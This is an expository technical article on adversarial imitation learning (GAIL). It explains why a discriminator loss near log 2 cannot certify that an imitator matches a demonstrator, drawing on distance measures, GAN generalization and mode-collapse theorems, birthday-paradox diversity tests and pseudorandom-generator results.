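# What a discriminator can and cannot guarantee about an imitator trained against it

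## How adversarial imitation works and what its loss measures

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, the imitator, learns how to act from recordings of a demonstrator, without a hand-written score for doing well. The demonstrator may be a human driver, a robot's operator or another trained model. Each recording is a list of pairs, and each pair holds a state, such as a camera image or a set of positions and speeds, and the action the demonstrator took in that state. The imitator uses these pairs to learn a policy, which is a rule that gives every action a probability in every state.

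The simplest method, behavioural cloning, treats the recordings as supervised data and fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. Its best-known weakness is compounding error, described in *Imitation Learning* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, 2022). One mistake takes the imitator into a state the demonstrator never visited, where the recordings give no guidance, so the next mistake is more likely and larger. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function that explains the demonstrator's choices, then trains a policy to maximise that reward. This copes better with long sequences, but many versions run a full course of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) within every step of the inference.

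Adversarial imitation does not need that inner loop. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, the method that most later work starts from. GAIL borrows the design of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and a second learns to classify images as real or generated. In GAIL the second network, the discriminator, classifies state-action pairs as the demonstrator's or the imitator's, and the imitator trains until the classification is hardly better than guessing. The method is attractive for safety because an imitator that nobody can tell from a careful human ought to be about as careful. But the discriminator is one network of fixed size with a fixed set of inputs, so how much we can conclude from its failure to tell them apart depends on which differences it could have detected.

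### The training loop

GAIL matches occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy π is a tally of how often the policy visits each pair of state s and action a:

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s | π)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The sum adds up the probability of being in s at each time step t = 0, 1, 2, …, with a discount γ slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Multiplying the occupancy measure by 1 − γ turns it into a probability distribution, and the formulas below use this form, with P for the demonstrator's distribution and Q for the imitator's. Each possible occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, a result that Ho and Ermon take from earlier work. So an imitator that matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure everywhere has copied the demonstrator's policy, provided that both choose their actions based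 on the current state alone.

Training goes round a loop:

1. Run the current policy in the environment, usually a simulator, and record the state-action pairs it produces.
2. Update the discriminator D, a network that gives each pair a number between 0 and 1. A gradient step raises its output on the imitator's pairs and lowers it on the demonstrator's.
3. Use log D(s,a) as the cost of taking action a in state s. Pairs typical of the demonstrator have a low D and so a strongly negative cost, which amounts to a reward. Pairs that give the imitator away cost close to zero, the highest cost there is.
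4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning so as to lower the total cost over the rest of the run. Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimization, an algorithm that limits how far the policy may move in one step.
5. Start again with the new policy.

The policy update accounts for penalties that arrive later in the run, which cloning does not. An action that looks fine by itself is therefore penalized if it leads to states the demonstrator never visited. The imitator needs a great many runs in the environment to learn this way, but it never needs to consult the demonstrator again.

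In one line, the objective is

min over π, max over D: E_Q[log D(s,a)] + E_P[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

where E_Q and E_P are averages over the imitator's and the demonstrator's pairs. The first term is largest when D is near 1 on the imitator's pairs, the second when D is near 0 on the demonstrator's, so maximising over D means training a good classifier. The policy has no influence on the second term, because the recordings are fixed. It can lower the sum only by moving its own pairs to places where D is low. H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, and λ sets how strongly the objective favours randomness. Ho and Ermon left it at zero on every task but one.

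When the discriminator D outputs ½ for every input, it is purely guessing, and its average loss per example is log 2, about 0.693. People who train these systems watch for this value.

Papers label the imitator and demonstrator differently, which can confuse anyone comparing them. Ho and Ermon give the imitator the label 1. Most current code gives it to the demonstrator, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out, and *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) writes the same objective with that labeling. The reward then becomes −log(1 − D), the form in the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025). Swapping the labels changes nothing of substance, but the formula that turns D into a reward can affect performance. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) compares several such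 formulas on simulated robots and on small Atari-like games. AIRL, a relative of GAIL, does slightly better than GAIL on the robots but poorly on the games, probably because its rewards there are mostly negative, so an agent scores best by ending the episode early.

Rewarding an agent for resembling the demonstrator can also make it do badly at the task. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a video game example in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the agent cannot do. The classifier learns that whoever collects a star is human, and the agent, trained to pursue stars, may end with very few points even though it could have matched the human's score.

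Still, the method worked when Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure run. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On the humanoid, it equalled the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never passed 60%. Cloning did better on Reacher, a simulated arm. Ho and Ermon measured the score on each task. Determining how close the two occupancy measures had come is a separate matter that requires a definition of distance.

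### A distance for every class of discriminators

Leave the training aside, and a discriminator is a function f that gives each pair a number between 0 and 1. Let F be the class of functions from which training can choose, for instance everything that a network with a given layout can compute. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, define the distance that belongs to F as the largest gap in average output that any of its members shows:

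d_F(P,Q) = max over f in F of | E_P[f] − E_Q[f] |

This distance is called the neural net distance when F is a class of networks with a bounded number of parameters. Statisticians call the general form an integral probability metric. Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, because functions in F may come arbitrarily close to the largest gap without any of them reaching it.

Let F hold every function with values from 0 to 1. The best choice is then a function that outputs 1 exactly where Q gives more probability than P, and 0 elsewhere. Its gap is the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. TV runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap at all). For safety, TV is the number we would most like to have, because it covers events that nobody thought to list. If TV is 0.01, the share of any kind of state-action pair, dangerous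 or otherwise, is at most one percentage point higher in the imitator's behaviour than in the demonstrator's. Some papers let f range from −1 to 1, which doubles the figure. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) does this, so the formulas here halve its TV.

If F instead contains all 1-Lipschitz functions, the result is the Wasserstein distance. The output of such a function changes by no more than the distance between two inputs, but its range is unlimited. By a classical theorem, the Wasserstein distance equals the smallest average distance over which probability must be moved to turn P into Q. It can differ greatly from TV. Suppose a demonstrator always drives at exactly 10 m/s and an imitator always drives at 10.01 m/s. Their TV is 1 because the speeds never coincide, while their Wasserstein distance is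 0.01 m/s. Most people would prefer the Wasserstein distance here. However, it depends on the choice of units and of what counts as near, and two actions that are numerically close may have very different consequences.

Using the largest class of functions would give TV, but TV cannot be estimated from recordings. If states are continuous, no pair that the imitator produces will exactly match a recorded one, so some function outputs 0 on the recordings and 1 on everything the imitator did. The estimate is then 1 even for a perfect copy. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that no amount of data fixes this without assumptions about the distributions. The Wasserstein estimate does converge, but in d dimensions (for d above 2) the error bound they give shrinks only as the sample size to the power −1/d. Halving that bound in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as much data. Ho and Ermon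 describe the same difficulty in training the imitator, since exactly matching a finite set of recordings would forbid every pair that the recordings lack. The comparison is therefore possible only if F is restricted. For networks of bounded size, Arora and colleagues prove that a moderate sample is enough for the measured distance to be close to the true one.

### What the logarithm adds

GAIL's objective averages logarithms, which brings in a different family of measures. The basic member is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio of two probabilities:

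KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

KL divergence is not symmetric, as Zheng and colleagues note. Forward KL, KL(P‖Q), averages over the demonstrator's behaviour and penalises an imitator for leaving out things the demonstrator does. It becomes infinite if the demonstrator sometimes does something to which the imitator gives no probability. Reverse KL, KL(Q‖P), averages over the imitator's behaviour, so it penalises actions the demonstrator wouldn't take. If an imitator runs a red light once in a million steps and the demonstrator never would, its reverse KL is infinite.

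Pinsker's inequality links KL to total variation:

TV(P,Q) ≤ √( KL/2 )

Pinsker's inequality holds for KL in either direction, so a KL of 0.02 guarantees a TV of at most 0.1. A small TV does not similarly guarantee a small KL. The imitator with the red light is an example, since its TV may be only one in a million.

Now suppose the discriminator can be any function at all. For a single pair, GAIL's objective is Q·log D + P·log(1 − D), and a line of calculus puts its maximum at D = Q/(P + Q), the imitator's share of the total probability there. Writing M for the average of the two distributions, (P + Q)/2, and putting this D back into the objective gives

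KL(Q‖M) + KL(P‖M) − 2 log 2 = 2·JS(P,Q) − 2 log 2

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the mean of the two KL terms. (Ho and Ermon's definition omits the factor ½ that Arora and colleagues include.) JS is 0 when P and Q are equal and log 2 when they do not overlap, and unlike KL it never becomes infinite.

On balanced data, the lowest loss any discriminator can reach is log 2 − JS, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. A real discriminator's loss is at least that high, so log 2 minus its loss on fresh data is a lower bound on JS. Showing that the distributions are close requires an upper bound, and a small gap between log 2 and the loss provides one only if we know that no other discriminator would have done better. Pinsker's inequality, applied to both KL terms in JS, would then bound the total variation distance by TV ≤ √(2·JS).

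### Accuracy, and a car at the wrong speed

Accuracy has an equally simple link to TV. Toss a fair coin to decide whether to draw a pair from the demonstrator or from the imitator, and let the discriminator answer "imitator" whenever the pair lies in some set A. The answer is right with probability

½·Q(A) + ½·(1 − P(A)) = ½·(1 + Q(A) − P(A))

For the best A, Q(A) − P(A) equals TV, so the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. The same calculation works for a restricted class F if each f in F gives the probability of answering "imitator" and F contains 1 − f whenever it contains f. The best accuracy within F is then (1 + d_F)/2. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove a more general result, that d_F equals, up to sign, the lowest risk a classifier from F can reach under a suitable loss.

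A maximum over fewer functions cannot be higher, so d_F ≤ TV for every class with values between 0 and 1. If a discriminator reaches 60% accuracy on fresh data, TV is at least 0.2. We can't infer anything about TV from 50% accuracy unless we also know that the class contained the right function.

Take a demonstrator that always drives at 10 m/s. The imitator stands still half the time and drives at 20 m/s the other half. The two never share a speed, so TV is 1, and the Wasserstein distance is 10 m/s. Let the discriminator be linear in speed, f(v) = a + b·v. Its average on the demonstrator is a + 10b. On the imitator it is ½·a + ½·(a + 20b), which is a + 10b again. Whatever a and b are, the gap is zero. Richer classes do better:

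| Functions in F (values from 0 to 1) | A best choice for telling the two apart | d_F | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in speed | Any; all show the same gap | 0 | 50% |
| A single speed threshold | "slower than 5 m/s" | 0.5 | 75% |
| Quadratic in speed | (v − 10)²/100 | 1 | 100% |
| All functions | "not exactly 10 m/s" | 1 | 100% |

A linear discriminator cannot tell these two drivers apart even with the logarithmic loss. Logistic regression on their speeds ends with a slope of zero, an output of ½ everywhere and a loss of exactly log 2. Liu, Bousquet and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning*, prove a general result for f-divergences, the family of measures that includes KL and Jensen-Shannon. If the discriminator is linear in a list of features, the imitators that minimise the objective are exactly those with the same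 feature averages as the demonstrator, whichever f-divergence the objective uses. They extend this moment-matching result to neural networks by treating a network as a large collection of linear discriminators. Christiano describes the linear case in terms of behaviour, saying that the imitator will reproduce every "linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstration. Driving at a steady 10 m/s is not such a quirk. Adding the square of the speed to the features would make it one, but somebody has to think of adding it, or the network has to be able to compute it.

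### A loss close to guessing

A robotics benchmark shows that a discriminator loss that looks good can be hard to interpret. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on a simulated version of Klask, a tabletop game in which two players steer magnetic pegs to knock a ball into each other's goal. Training was stable, with a discriminator loss of about 0.68 and an accuracy of 55–60%. If that discriminator had been the best possible, JS would have been about 0.013 and TV at most 0.16, which is close imitation by most standards. But the imitator played poorly, drifting passively towards the centre of the board, and its peg ended up in a goal more often than a behavioural-cloning baseline's did.

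The training recipe may be part of the explanation, because it froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the imitator's samples passed 75%. The commands also differed sharply. The expert policy never commanded more than 0.2 m/s, while the imitator commanded exactly 1.0 m/s, its limit, on 99.65% of steps. A rule that checks command size should separate the two almost perfectly, which would put TV near 1. Sohm and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may have relied on command size, but they call the cause confounded and do not blame GAIL itself. That seems right, although a discriminator that made full use of command size would have scored far above 60%. Whatever the cause, nobody could have determined from the loss alone whether the imitator was close to the expert or the discriminator was weak. *TAD* (2026), a method for training robot policies from a teacher's recorded trajectories,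 also recognizes that discriminator accuracy and task success can diverge.

A small loss can still be informative. Li and Dou (2020), in *Making Method of Moments Great Again*, prove that for some families of distributions, including those that two-layer networks can generate, matching simple averages of low degree is enough to learn the whole distribution. Even a weak discriminator would be enough for such a family, though it fails completely in the car example. A practitioner who sees a loss of 0.69 has no direct way of telling which case applies. The question is therefore what one must know about the discriminator, the demonstrator and the imitator to draw any conclusion about the imitator from a small loss.

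## A bounded discriminator cannot detect missing variety

The linear discriminator in the car example fails because it is so simple, but a bigger network can also fail if its size is limited. A moderate sample is enough to measure d_F for such a network, but Arora and colleagues proved that d_F can be close to zero for an imitator that leaves out almost everything the demonstrator might do. Omitting whole kinds of behaviour is called mode dropping, or mode collapse in most papers on GANs. Their analysis concerns image generators but uses nothing specific to images, so most of it carries over to state-action pairs.

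### Why samples cannot reveal the stronger distances

Arora and colleagues start with the distances one would prefer to use, Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein, and a very plain source of data: a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions with variance 1/d in each direction. When d is large, nearly every point drawn from it has length close to 1, and two independent points are nearly at right angles, which puts them about 1.4 apart. Now draw m points and let the imitator be the distribution that picks one of these m at random. Their Lemma 1 gives its distance from the source:

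JS = log 2 and Wasserstein distance ≥ 1.1

JS is at its maximum because the two distributions do not overlap. The source is continuous, so it gives zero probability to any finite set of points, while the imitator gives all of its probability to such a set. For the Wasserstein distance, the chance that a fresh point from the source falls within 1.2 of any stored point is at most m times a quantity that shrinks exponentially with d. In 1,000 dimensions, a fresh point comes that close to a given stored point less than once in ten billion draws, so even with a million stored points, almost all of the source's probability would have to move at least 1.2 to reach one. To reduce the distance, the number of samples m would have to grow exponentially with d.

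This makes the measured distance wrong in both directions. As with total variation, even a perfect imitator appears far from the demonstrator, because samples from the two lie at least 1.1 apart and their JS is log 2, the maximum. Adding a little noise to both samples, a common remedy, still leaves JS within 1/m of that maximum. If the imitator has memorised the recordings, its samples match them almost exactly, so the measured distance is near zero while the true Wasserstein distance is above 1. The second error is worse for safety because it makes a bad imitator look good.

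### What a bounded network can measure

For a discriminator with p adjustable parameters, the measured distance does track the true one. Arora and colleagues call this property generalization, by analogy with a classifier whose training error predicts its test error. Their Theorem 3.1, written here for the plain distance d_F, requires this many samples from each side:

m ≥ c · p · log(L·p/ε) / ε²

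Here c is a fixed, unspecified constant, and L limits how fast the network's output can change as its parameters change. With that many samples, the measured and true distances differ by at most ε, except with probability e^(−p). A version of the theorem with an extra factor covers the logarithmic objective, provided the logarithm is bounded below.

The proof uses the fact that only a limited number of discriminators differ noticeably from one another. For a single discriminator fixed in advance, the average output on m samples is close to the true average, and the chance of an error above ε/4 falls exponentially with ε²m. But training picks the discriminator after seeing the data, so the estimate has to be good for all of the infinitely many discriminators at once. Arora and colleagues therefore cover the parameter space with a finite grid, fine enough that every discriminator has a neighbour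 on the grid whose output differs from its own by at most ε/8. In p dimensions, the grid needs roughly e^(p·log(Lp/ε)) points. The failure probabilities of all the grid points still add up to a tiny total (a union bound) if ε²m exceeds p·log(Lp/ε) by a large enough factor, which gives the sample bound. Any other discriminator has at most its neighbour's error of ε/4, plus ε/8 for the difference in their true averages and ε/8 for the difference in their measured ones. This makes the error at most ε/2 for the demonstrator and at most ε/2 for the imitator.

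Reusing the same recordings in every round of adversarial imitation does not invalidate the estimate. The part of the proof about the demonstrator does not depend on the imitator, so it holds for every imitator produced during training, as long as each one generates fresh samples.

Arora and colleagues use the number of parameters p as their measure of a discriminator's capacity, meaning the range of different functions it can compute. A finer measure is the Rademacher complexity, which records how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. Attach a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1, to each of n data points and let the class do its best to match the signs:

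R_n(F) = average of max over f in F of | (1/n) · Σ σᵢ·f(xᵢ) |

If F holds every function with values from 0 to 1, some f equals 1 on the points with a plus sign and 0 on the rest, so the complexity stays near ½ however many points there are. For networks with p parameters, the complexity falls roughly as √(p/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai, Ma and Risteski, 2018) shows that the measured distance differs from the true one by at most four times this complexity on average. Setting √(p/n) = ε gives n = p/ε² again. But a network with many parameters and tight limits on its weights may have a low Rademacher complexity, so a parameter count can overstate how well a discriminator tells distributions apart.

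### A hundred million points that pass

Theorem 3.1 helps with estimating d_F, but it also implies that d_F can miss a lack of variety. If m samples are enough to estimate every discriminator's average within ε, then an imitator that only repeats those m samples also matches the demonstrator's averages within ε. By Corollary 3.2, for any demonstrator there is a distribution on about p/ε² points, up to logarithmic factors, that no discriminator with p parameters can tell from the demonstrator by more than ε.

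Suppose a discriminator has p = 1,000,000 parameters and ε = 0.1. Then p/ε² is 100 million. Multiplying this by the logarithm and the unspecified constant c gives a sufficient number of stored points, though fewer may be enough. The logarithm is about 16 when L is 1, and larger in deep networks, where L can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Against an imitator with enough points, the best discriminator in the class has an accuracy of at most (1 + 0.1)/2, or 55%. Yet if the demonstrator's behaviour is continuous, the total variation distance between the two is 1. A rule that looked up each pair in the imitator's store would separate them perfectly, but a network with a million parameters is too small to store a list of 100 million entries.

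Giving the discriminator more data does not help, because it is limited by its size. The corollary bounds the gap between the imitator and the demonstrator's true distribution, which is equivalent to giving the discriminator unlimited recordings. The stored points also need not come from the training recordings. They can be any independent sample from the demonstrator, so someone who checked the imitator's output for copies of the training data might find none.

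A driving policy of this kind only replays stored demonstrations. At ten decisions a second, 100 million state-action pairs amount to about 116 days of continuous driving. Every stored action is one the demonstrator took, so the imitator does nothing strange in a situation it has stored. But a situation that arises once in a billion steps, or about once in three years of non-stop driving, has a 90% chance of being absent. Emergency manoeuvres are rare in this way, and papers have studied the loss of rare behaviour in simulated control and highway driving. The arithmetic understates the problem, because the theorem assumes independent samples and consecutive moments on the road are almost identical. Collecting 100 million independent pairs would take far more than 116 days of driving.

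An image generator can produce any picture directly, but a driving policy chooses only its actions, and the environment determines the next state. In a deterministic simulator with a fixed set of starting positions, a replaying policy can follow its stored runs to the end, and the corollary applies if we treat each run as one data point. On a real road, the policy would soon reach a state that is not in its stored runs. The corollary does not cover what it does from there, which might be so unlike the demonstrator's behavior that even a small discriminator would catch it.

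### No size of discriminator is right

Bai and colleagues describe this as a dilemma: "powerful discriminators cause overfitting, whereas weak discriminators cannot detect mode collapse". A discriminator chosen from all functions, or all 1-Lipschitz functions, would detect missing behaviour if it had access to the true distributions, but Lemma 1 shows that its results on samples are useless in high dimensions. If the class is restricted to modest networks, the distance it defines can be estimated reliably from samples, but that distance does not reflect the missing behaviour.

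Choosing a discriminator of intermediate size does not solve this, because the number of recordings needed to train it and the number of stored points sufficient to pass it both grow in proportion to its number of parameters, p. Estimating d_F within ε takes about p/ε² recordings, and about p/ε² stored points are enough to push d_F below ε. With n recordings, the theorem therefore guarantees accurate estimates only for discriminators with up to about nε² parameters, and an imitator that stores about n points can pass any of them. On this argument, nobody can certify much more variety in the imitator than the recordings contain.

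The argument's weakness is that it allows for any demonstrator and any imitator. Bai and colleagues avoid the dilemma by designing discriminators for one known family of imitators, though these need not be good at detecting anything outside that family. In support of the argument, Arora and colleagues note that researchers on pseudorandomness, who study simple sources that pass for random ones, had already proved similar results.

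Adding an encoder to a GAN has not removed the problem in theory. BiGAN and ALI add one, partly to try to prevent mode collapse. The encoder is a network that maps each image back to the random input that could have produced it. *Theoretical limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) extends the negative result to these models. It shows that a near-optimal solution exists in which the encoder extracts only noise from the images and the generator produces a finite set of images, whose size grows more slowly than the square of the discriminator's size.

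### Counting duplicates

None of this proves that real generators produce so little variety. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017), Arora and Zhang devised a test based on the birthday paradox. With 365 possible birthdays, 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share one.

The reason is that pairs accumulate quickly. A sample of s images contains about s²/2 pairs. If the generator picks uniformly from N images, each pair matches with probability 1/N, and the chance of at least one match is about

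1 − e^(−s²/(2N))

If a generator draws uniformly from N images, the chance of a duplicate among s samples is one half when N is about 0.7·s². So if samples of size s contain a duplicate about half the time, the generator's support (the set of images it can produce) contains about s² images. The test can mislead when some images are much more likely than others. A generator that produced one image 10% of the time and never repeated any other would typically produce a duplicate within about 20 samples. Arora and Zhang argue that such a generator has failed anyway.

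Real generators have continuous outputs and never repeat an image exactly, so the test looks for near-duplicates. A program selects the 20 most similar pairs in a sample, and a person judges whether the two images in any pair are near-duplicates. A better similarity measure could only find more duplicates, so Arora and Zhang treat their figures as upper bounds. The bounds still depend on what the person counts as a duplicate.

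They first tested three kinds of GAN on CelebA, a collection of just over 200,000 photographs of celebrities. DCGAN is a standard design built from convolutional networks, MIX+DCGAN combines three DCGANs, and ALI has a discriminator about the same size as DCGAN's. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, they tested each category separately using a Stacked GAN, which was the best-scoring generator on that set at the time.

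| Generator | Trained on | Sample size with an even chance of a duplicate | Estimated support |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN and MIX+DCGAN | Faces | about 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI | Faces | about 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Cars, frogs | 50 each | 2,500 per category |
| Stacked GAN | Cats, trucks | 100 each | 10,000 per category |
| Stacked GAN | Horses | 200 | 40,000 |
| Stacked GAN | Dogs | 300 | 90,000 |
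| Stacked GAN | Aeroplanes, birds, deer, ships | 500 each | 250,000 per category |

CIFAR-10 has 6,000 pictures of cars, so this generator appears to produce fewer distinct cars than the dataset contains. The duplicates were not copies of training images. The nearest training image usually looked quite different, which fits the theory's prediction that a generator can produce few distinct images without memorising its training data. Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes and found that the estimated support grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. This agrees with the factor of p in p/ε², although they call the experiment crude. Two further tests were inconclusive. On photographs of bedrooms, the closest pairs were mostly corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 samples. The faces from variational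 autoencoders, an older type of generator trained without a discriminator, were too blurry to tell whether two were the same.

The figures are rough. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, a survey by Padala and Gujar (2018), summarizes the later conference version, *Do GANs learn the distribution?* by Arora, Risteski and Zhang. It gives the smaller of the two face estimates as 640,000, about three times the number of training photographs, rather than 160,000, which is slightly below that number. Even 640,000 is small for human faces in every combination of features, pose, expression and lighting.

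Image generation has since moved largely to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image step by step and need no discriminator. Their output also lacks variety. *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them* (Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) matched each generated image to the most similar training image and counted how many different training images were matched. It used the rate of repeats to estimate how many would be matched in an unlimited sample, and corrected for the repeats that real photographs also produce. No model tested exceeded 77% of the training data's diversity.

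Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, compared images from GANs and diffusion models with held-out real images, using a score that roughly counts the distinct kinds of image in a sample. On several standard datasets, the generated images scored lower at every sample size tested, up to 20,000. When the researchers trained a recent GAN, StyleGAN-XL, on 1,000,000, 500,000 and 100,000 images, smaller training sets produced less diverse output. They suggest that limited data is part of the cause, since a finite sample is on average less diverse than its source and a generator fitted to the sample reproduces that lower diversity. A weak discriminator therefore cannot be the only cause of missing variety, and low diversity in a GAN is not by itself evidence of the failure described in Corollary 3.2.

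### Whether training ends up there

Corollary 3.2 proves that an impoverished imitator exists, but it doesn't show that training finds one. Arora and colleagues also show that if a small generator can produce any single point, about p/ε² such generators can be combined into one larger network with on the order of p²/ε² parameters, up to logarithmic factors. Against this network, a discriminator can do little better than output ½ everywhere. Neither side could then improve its result by more than ε by changing its parameters, so training that reached this point would look finished. But they add that gradient descent may not easily find an equilibrium even when one exists, and they leave convergence as an open problem.

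The birthday test shows that popular GANs of 2017 ended up with small repertoires, but not that this happened for the reason the theorem gives. With the original DCGAN estimate of 160,000 points and ε = 0.1, the corollary covers discriminators of at most about 1,600 parameters, and the logarithm and the constant reduce that number further. Image discriminators are far larger. Either many fewer points suffice than the theorem requires, or a larger gap remained and the discriminators could have detected the missing variety but were never trained well enough to do so.

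Bai and colleagues favour the second explanation. They observe that a well-trained discriminator can often tell a GAN's output from real data, which would be impossible if training had made d_F small. In practice, people tune the two networks to keep pace, so the discriminator is seldom the best in its class and the reported loss is not d_F. In their experiments on synthetic data, where they could calculate the true distance, d_F on test data tracked it well. They conjecture that real GANs lack diversity because of poor optimisation rather than a shortage of data or discriminating power.

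If Bai and colleagues are right about a given imitator, someone could expose the missing behaviour by freezing the imitator and training a new discriminator of the same size to its limit. If the imitator is instead of the kind in Corollary 3.2, that new discriminator would also stay near 50%, and only a larger one, or one designed with the missing behaviour in mind, could detect what is missing.

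## Pseudorandom generators that pass every practical discriminator

The imitators in Corollary 3.2 pass because they store more points than the discriminator can, so a discriminator large enough to store the whole list would catch them. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives strong evidence that making the discriminator much larger than the imitator does not work in general. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, some imitators fool discriminators far more complex than themselves.

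### A short seed and a long output

The lecture notes for the University of Ottawa's *CSI 5138* (2023), a course on computational complexity, define a pseudorandom generator as an efficient deterministic algorithm that turns a short random seed into a longer output. Without the seed, no efficient test can distinguish this output from a truly random string. A test is a discriminator that outputs yes or no, and its advantage is the difference between how often it accepts the generator's output and how often it accepts random strings. d_F is the largest advantage that any test in a class F achieves.

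A generator that stretches a 100-bit seed into 200 bits can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^200 possible strings, or about one in 10^30, because each seed gives one output. A test that accepts exactly these strings has an advantage of at least 1 − 2^(−100), so the total variation distance from true randomness is almost exactly 1. More than 99.8% of random strings also differ in at least 21 places from everything the generator can produce. About 1.8 × 10^27 strings differ from a given string in 20 places or fewer, so the strings that close to any of the generator's outputs make up at most about 0.14% of the total.

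The obvious way to run this test is to try every seed, which takes about 40,000 years at 10^18 seeds per second. Cryptographers aim to design generators that no test can beat by a much faster method. If they succeed, no output bit is noticeably biased and no two are noticeably correlated, because a fast program could detect either.

Some pseudorandom generators use more computation than the tests they fool, much as the imitators in Corollary 3.2 are larger than their discriminators. Cryptographic generators fool tests that use more computation than the generator. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), they exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would show that P ≠ NP.

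### Generators that a shallow network can compute

Some pseudorandom generators translate poorly into neural networks. If Chen and colleagues copied an arbitrary circuit into a network, the network's Lipschitz constant (the limit on how fast its output can change with its input) could grow exponentially with the circuit's depth. The imitator would then come from a richer class than its discriminators, which would make the result much less interesting.

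They assume instead that local pseudorandom generators exist, in which each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits. From here on, m is the length of the seed and d the length of the output. For some constant c > 1, a local generator is assumed to stretch m bits to at least m^c bits, with every test of polynomial size (bounded by some fixed power of m) having only a negligible advantage against it (one that shrinks faster than every fixed power of 1/m).

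The computer scientist Oded Goldreich proposed the best-known candidate. For each output bit, pick a few positions in the seed at random, publish the choice, and apply the same fixed rule to the bits in those positions. One popular rule reads five bits and outputs the XOR of the first three with the AND of the last two, so 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 gives 1. A network needs very little to compute such a rule. If +1 and −1 stand for the two values of a bit, XOR becomes multiplication, and

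x₁ · x₂ = |x₁ + x₂| − 1

Two ReLU units, which output max(0, z), are enough for the absolute value. A network of constant size can therefore compute each output bit.

### What the theorem states

Theorem 1.1 concerns a target distribution over d numbers, which in imitation would be the demonstrator's behaviour. It makes three assumptions:

- Local pseudorandom generators exist.
- Some ReLU network of constant depth, with polynomial size and Lipschitz constant, produces the target exactly from uniform random numbers. The count of these numbers, like d, is at most polynomial in m.
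- The target is diverse, meaning that every distribution on at most 2^m points is at least a constant Wasserstein distance away from it.

Then for every sufficiently large m, there is another ReLU network G, also of constant depth and polynomial size, that takes m Gaussian random numbers as its seed. No ReLU discriminator of polynomial depth, size and Lipschitz constant can tell G's output from the target, yet the Wasserstein distance between them stays above a constant. (The formal version also limits the precision of the discriminator's weights.)

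Diversity is a mild condition. Chen and colleagues prove a bound implying that it takes more than about 2^2,900 points to approximate the uniform distribution on a 1,000-dimensional cube to within a Wasserstein distance of ½. They show that the outputs of certain random networks are also diverse. The theorem does not apply to a demonstrator who always does one of a few things, because that demonstrator is not diverse.

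A constant gap may be small in practice. For strings of +1s and −1s, the proof guarantees a Wasserstein distance of nearly 2. Two strings that differ in one place are 2 apart, while two random 200-bit strings are typically about 20 apart. But the true gap can be much larger than the guaranteed one. In the example with the 100-bit seed, counting neighbourhoods shows that the Wasserstein distance is above 9.

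As with Corollary 3.2, collecting more recordings does not help, because the theorem compares exact averages over the two distributions. The imitator's architecture is not the obstacle either, since a network of the same general kind produces the target perfectly. G is only almost optimal, because the perfect copy has a gap of exactly zero. But detecting an advantage of δ takes roughly 1/δ² samples, so a negligible advantage cannot be detected with polynomially many samples. With a Gaussian seed, a smaller gap requires a larger Lipschitz constant in G. If that constant must stay polynomial, the proof can make the gap smaller than any inverse power of m chosen in advance, but not smaller than all of them at once.

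### From bits to continuous outputs

Goldreich's generator produces bits, while images and motor commands are continuous. Chen and colleagues bridge the gap as follows:

1. Use the local generator to stretch m random bits into a longer pseudorandom string.
2. Cut the string into groups and read each group as a binary fraction. Ten truly random bits give a random multiple of 1/1,024, which is within a Wasserstein distance of 1/1,024 of a uniform number between 0 and 1. A 200-bit string yields 20 such numbers.
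3. Feed these numbers into the network that produces the target from uniform random numbers.
4. Replace each seed bit with a Gaussian number passed through a steep ramp, which outputs −1 for clearly negative inputs and +1 for clearly positive ones. Only inputs very close to zero land in between, and a steeper ramp makes them rarer.

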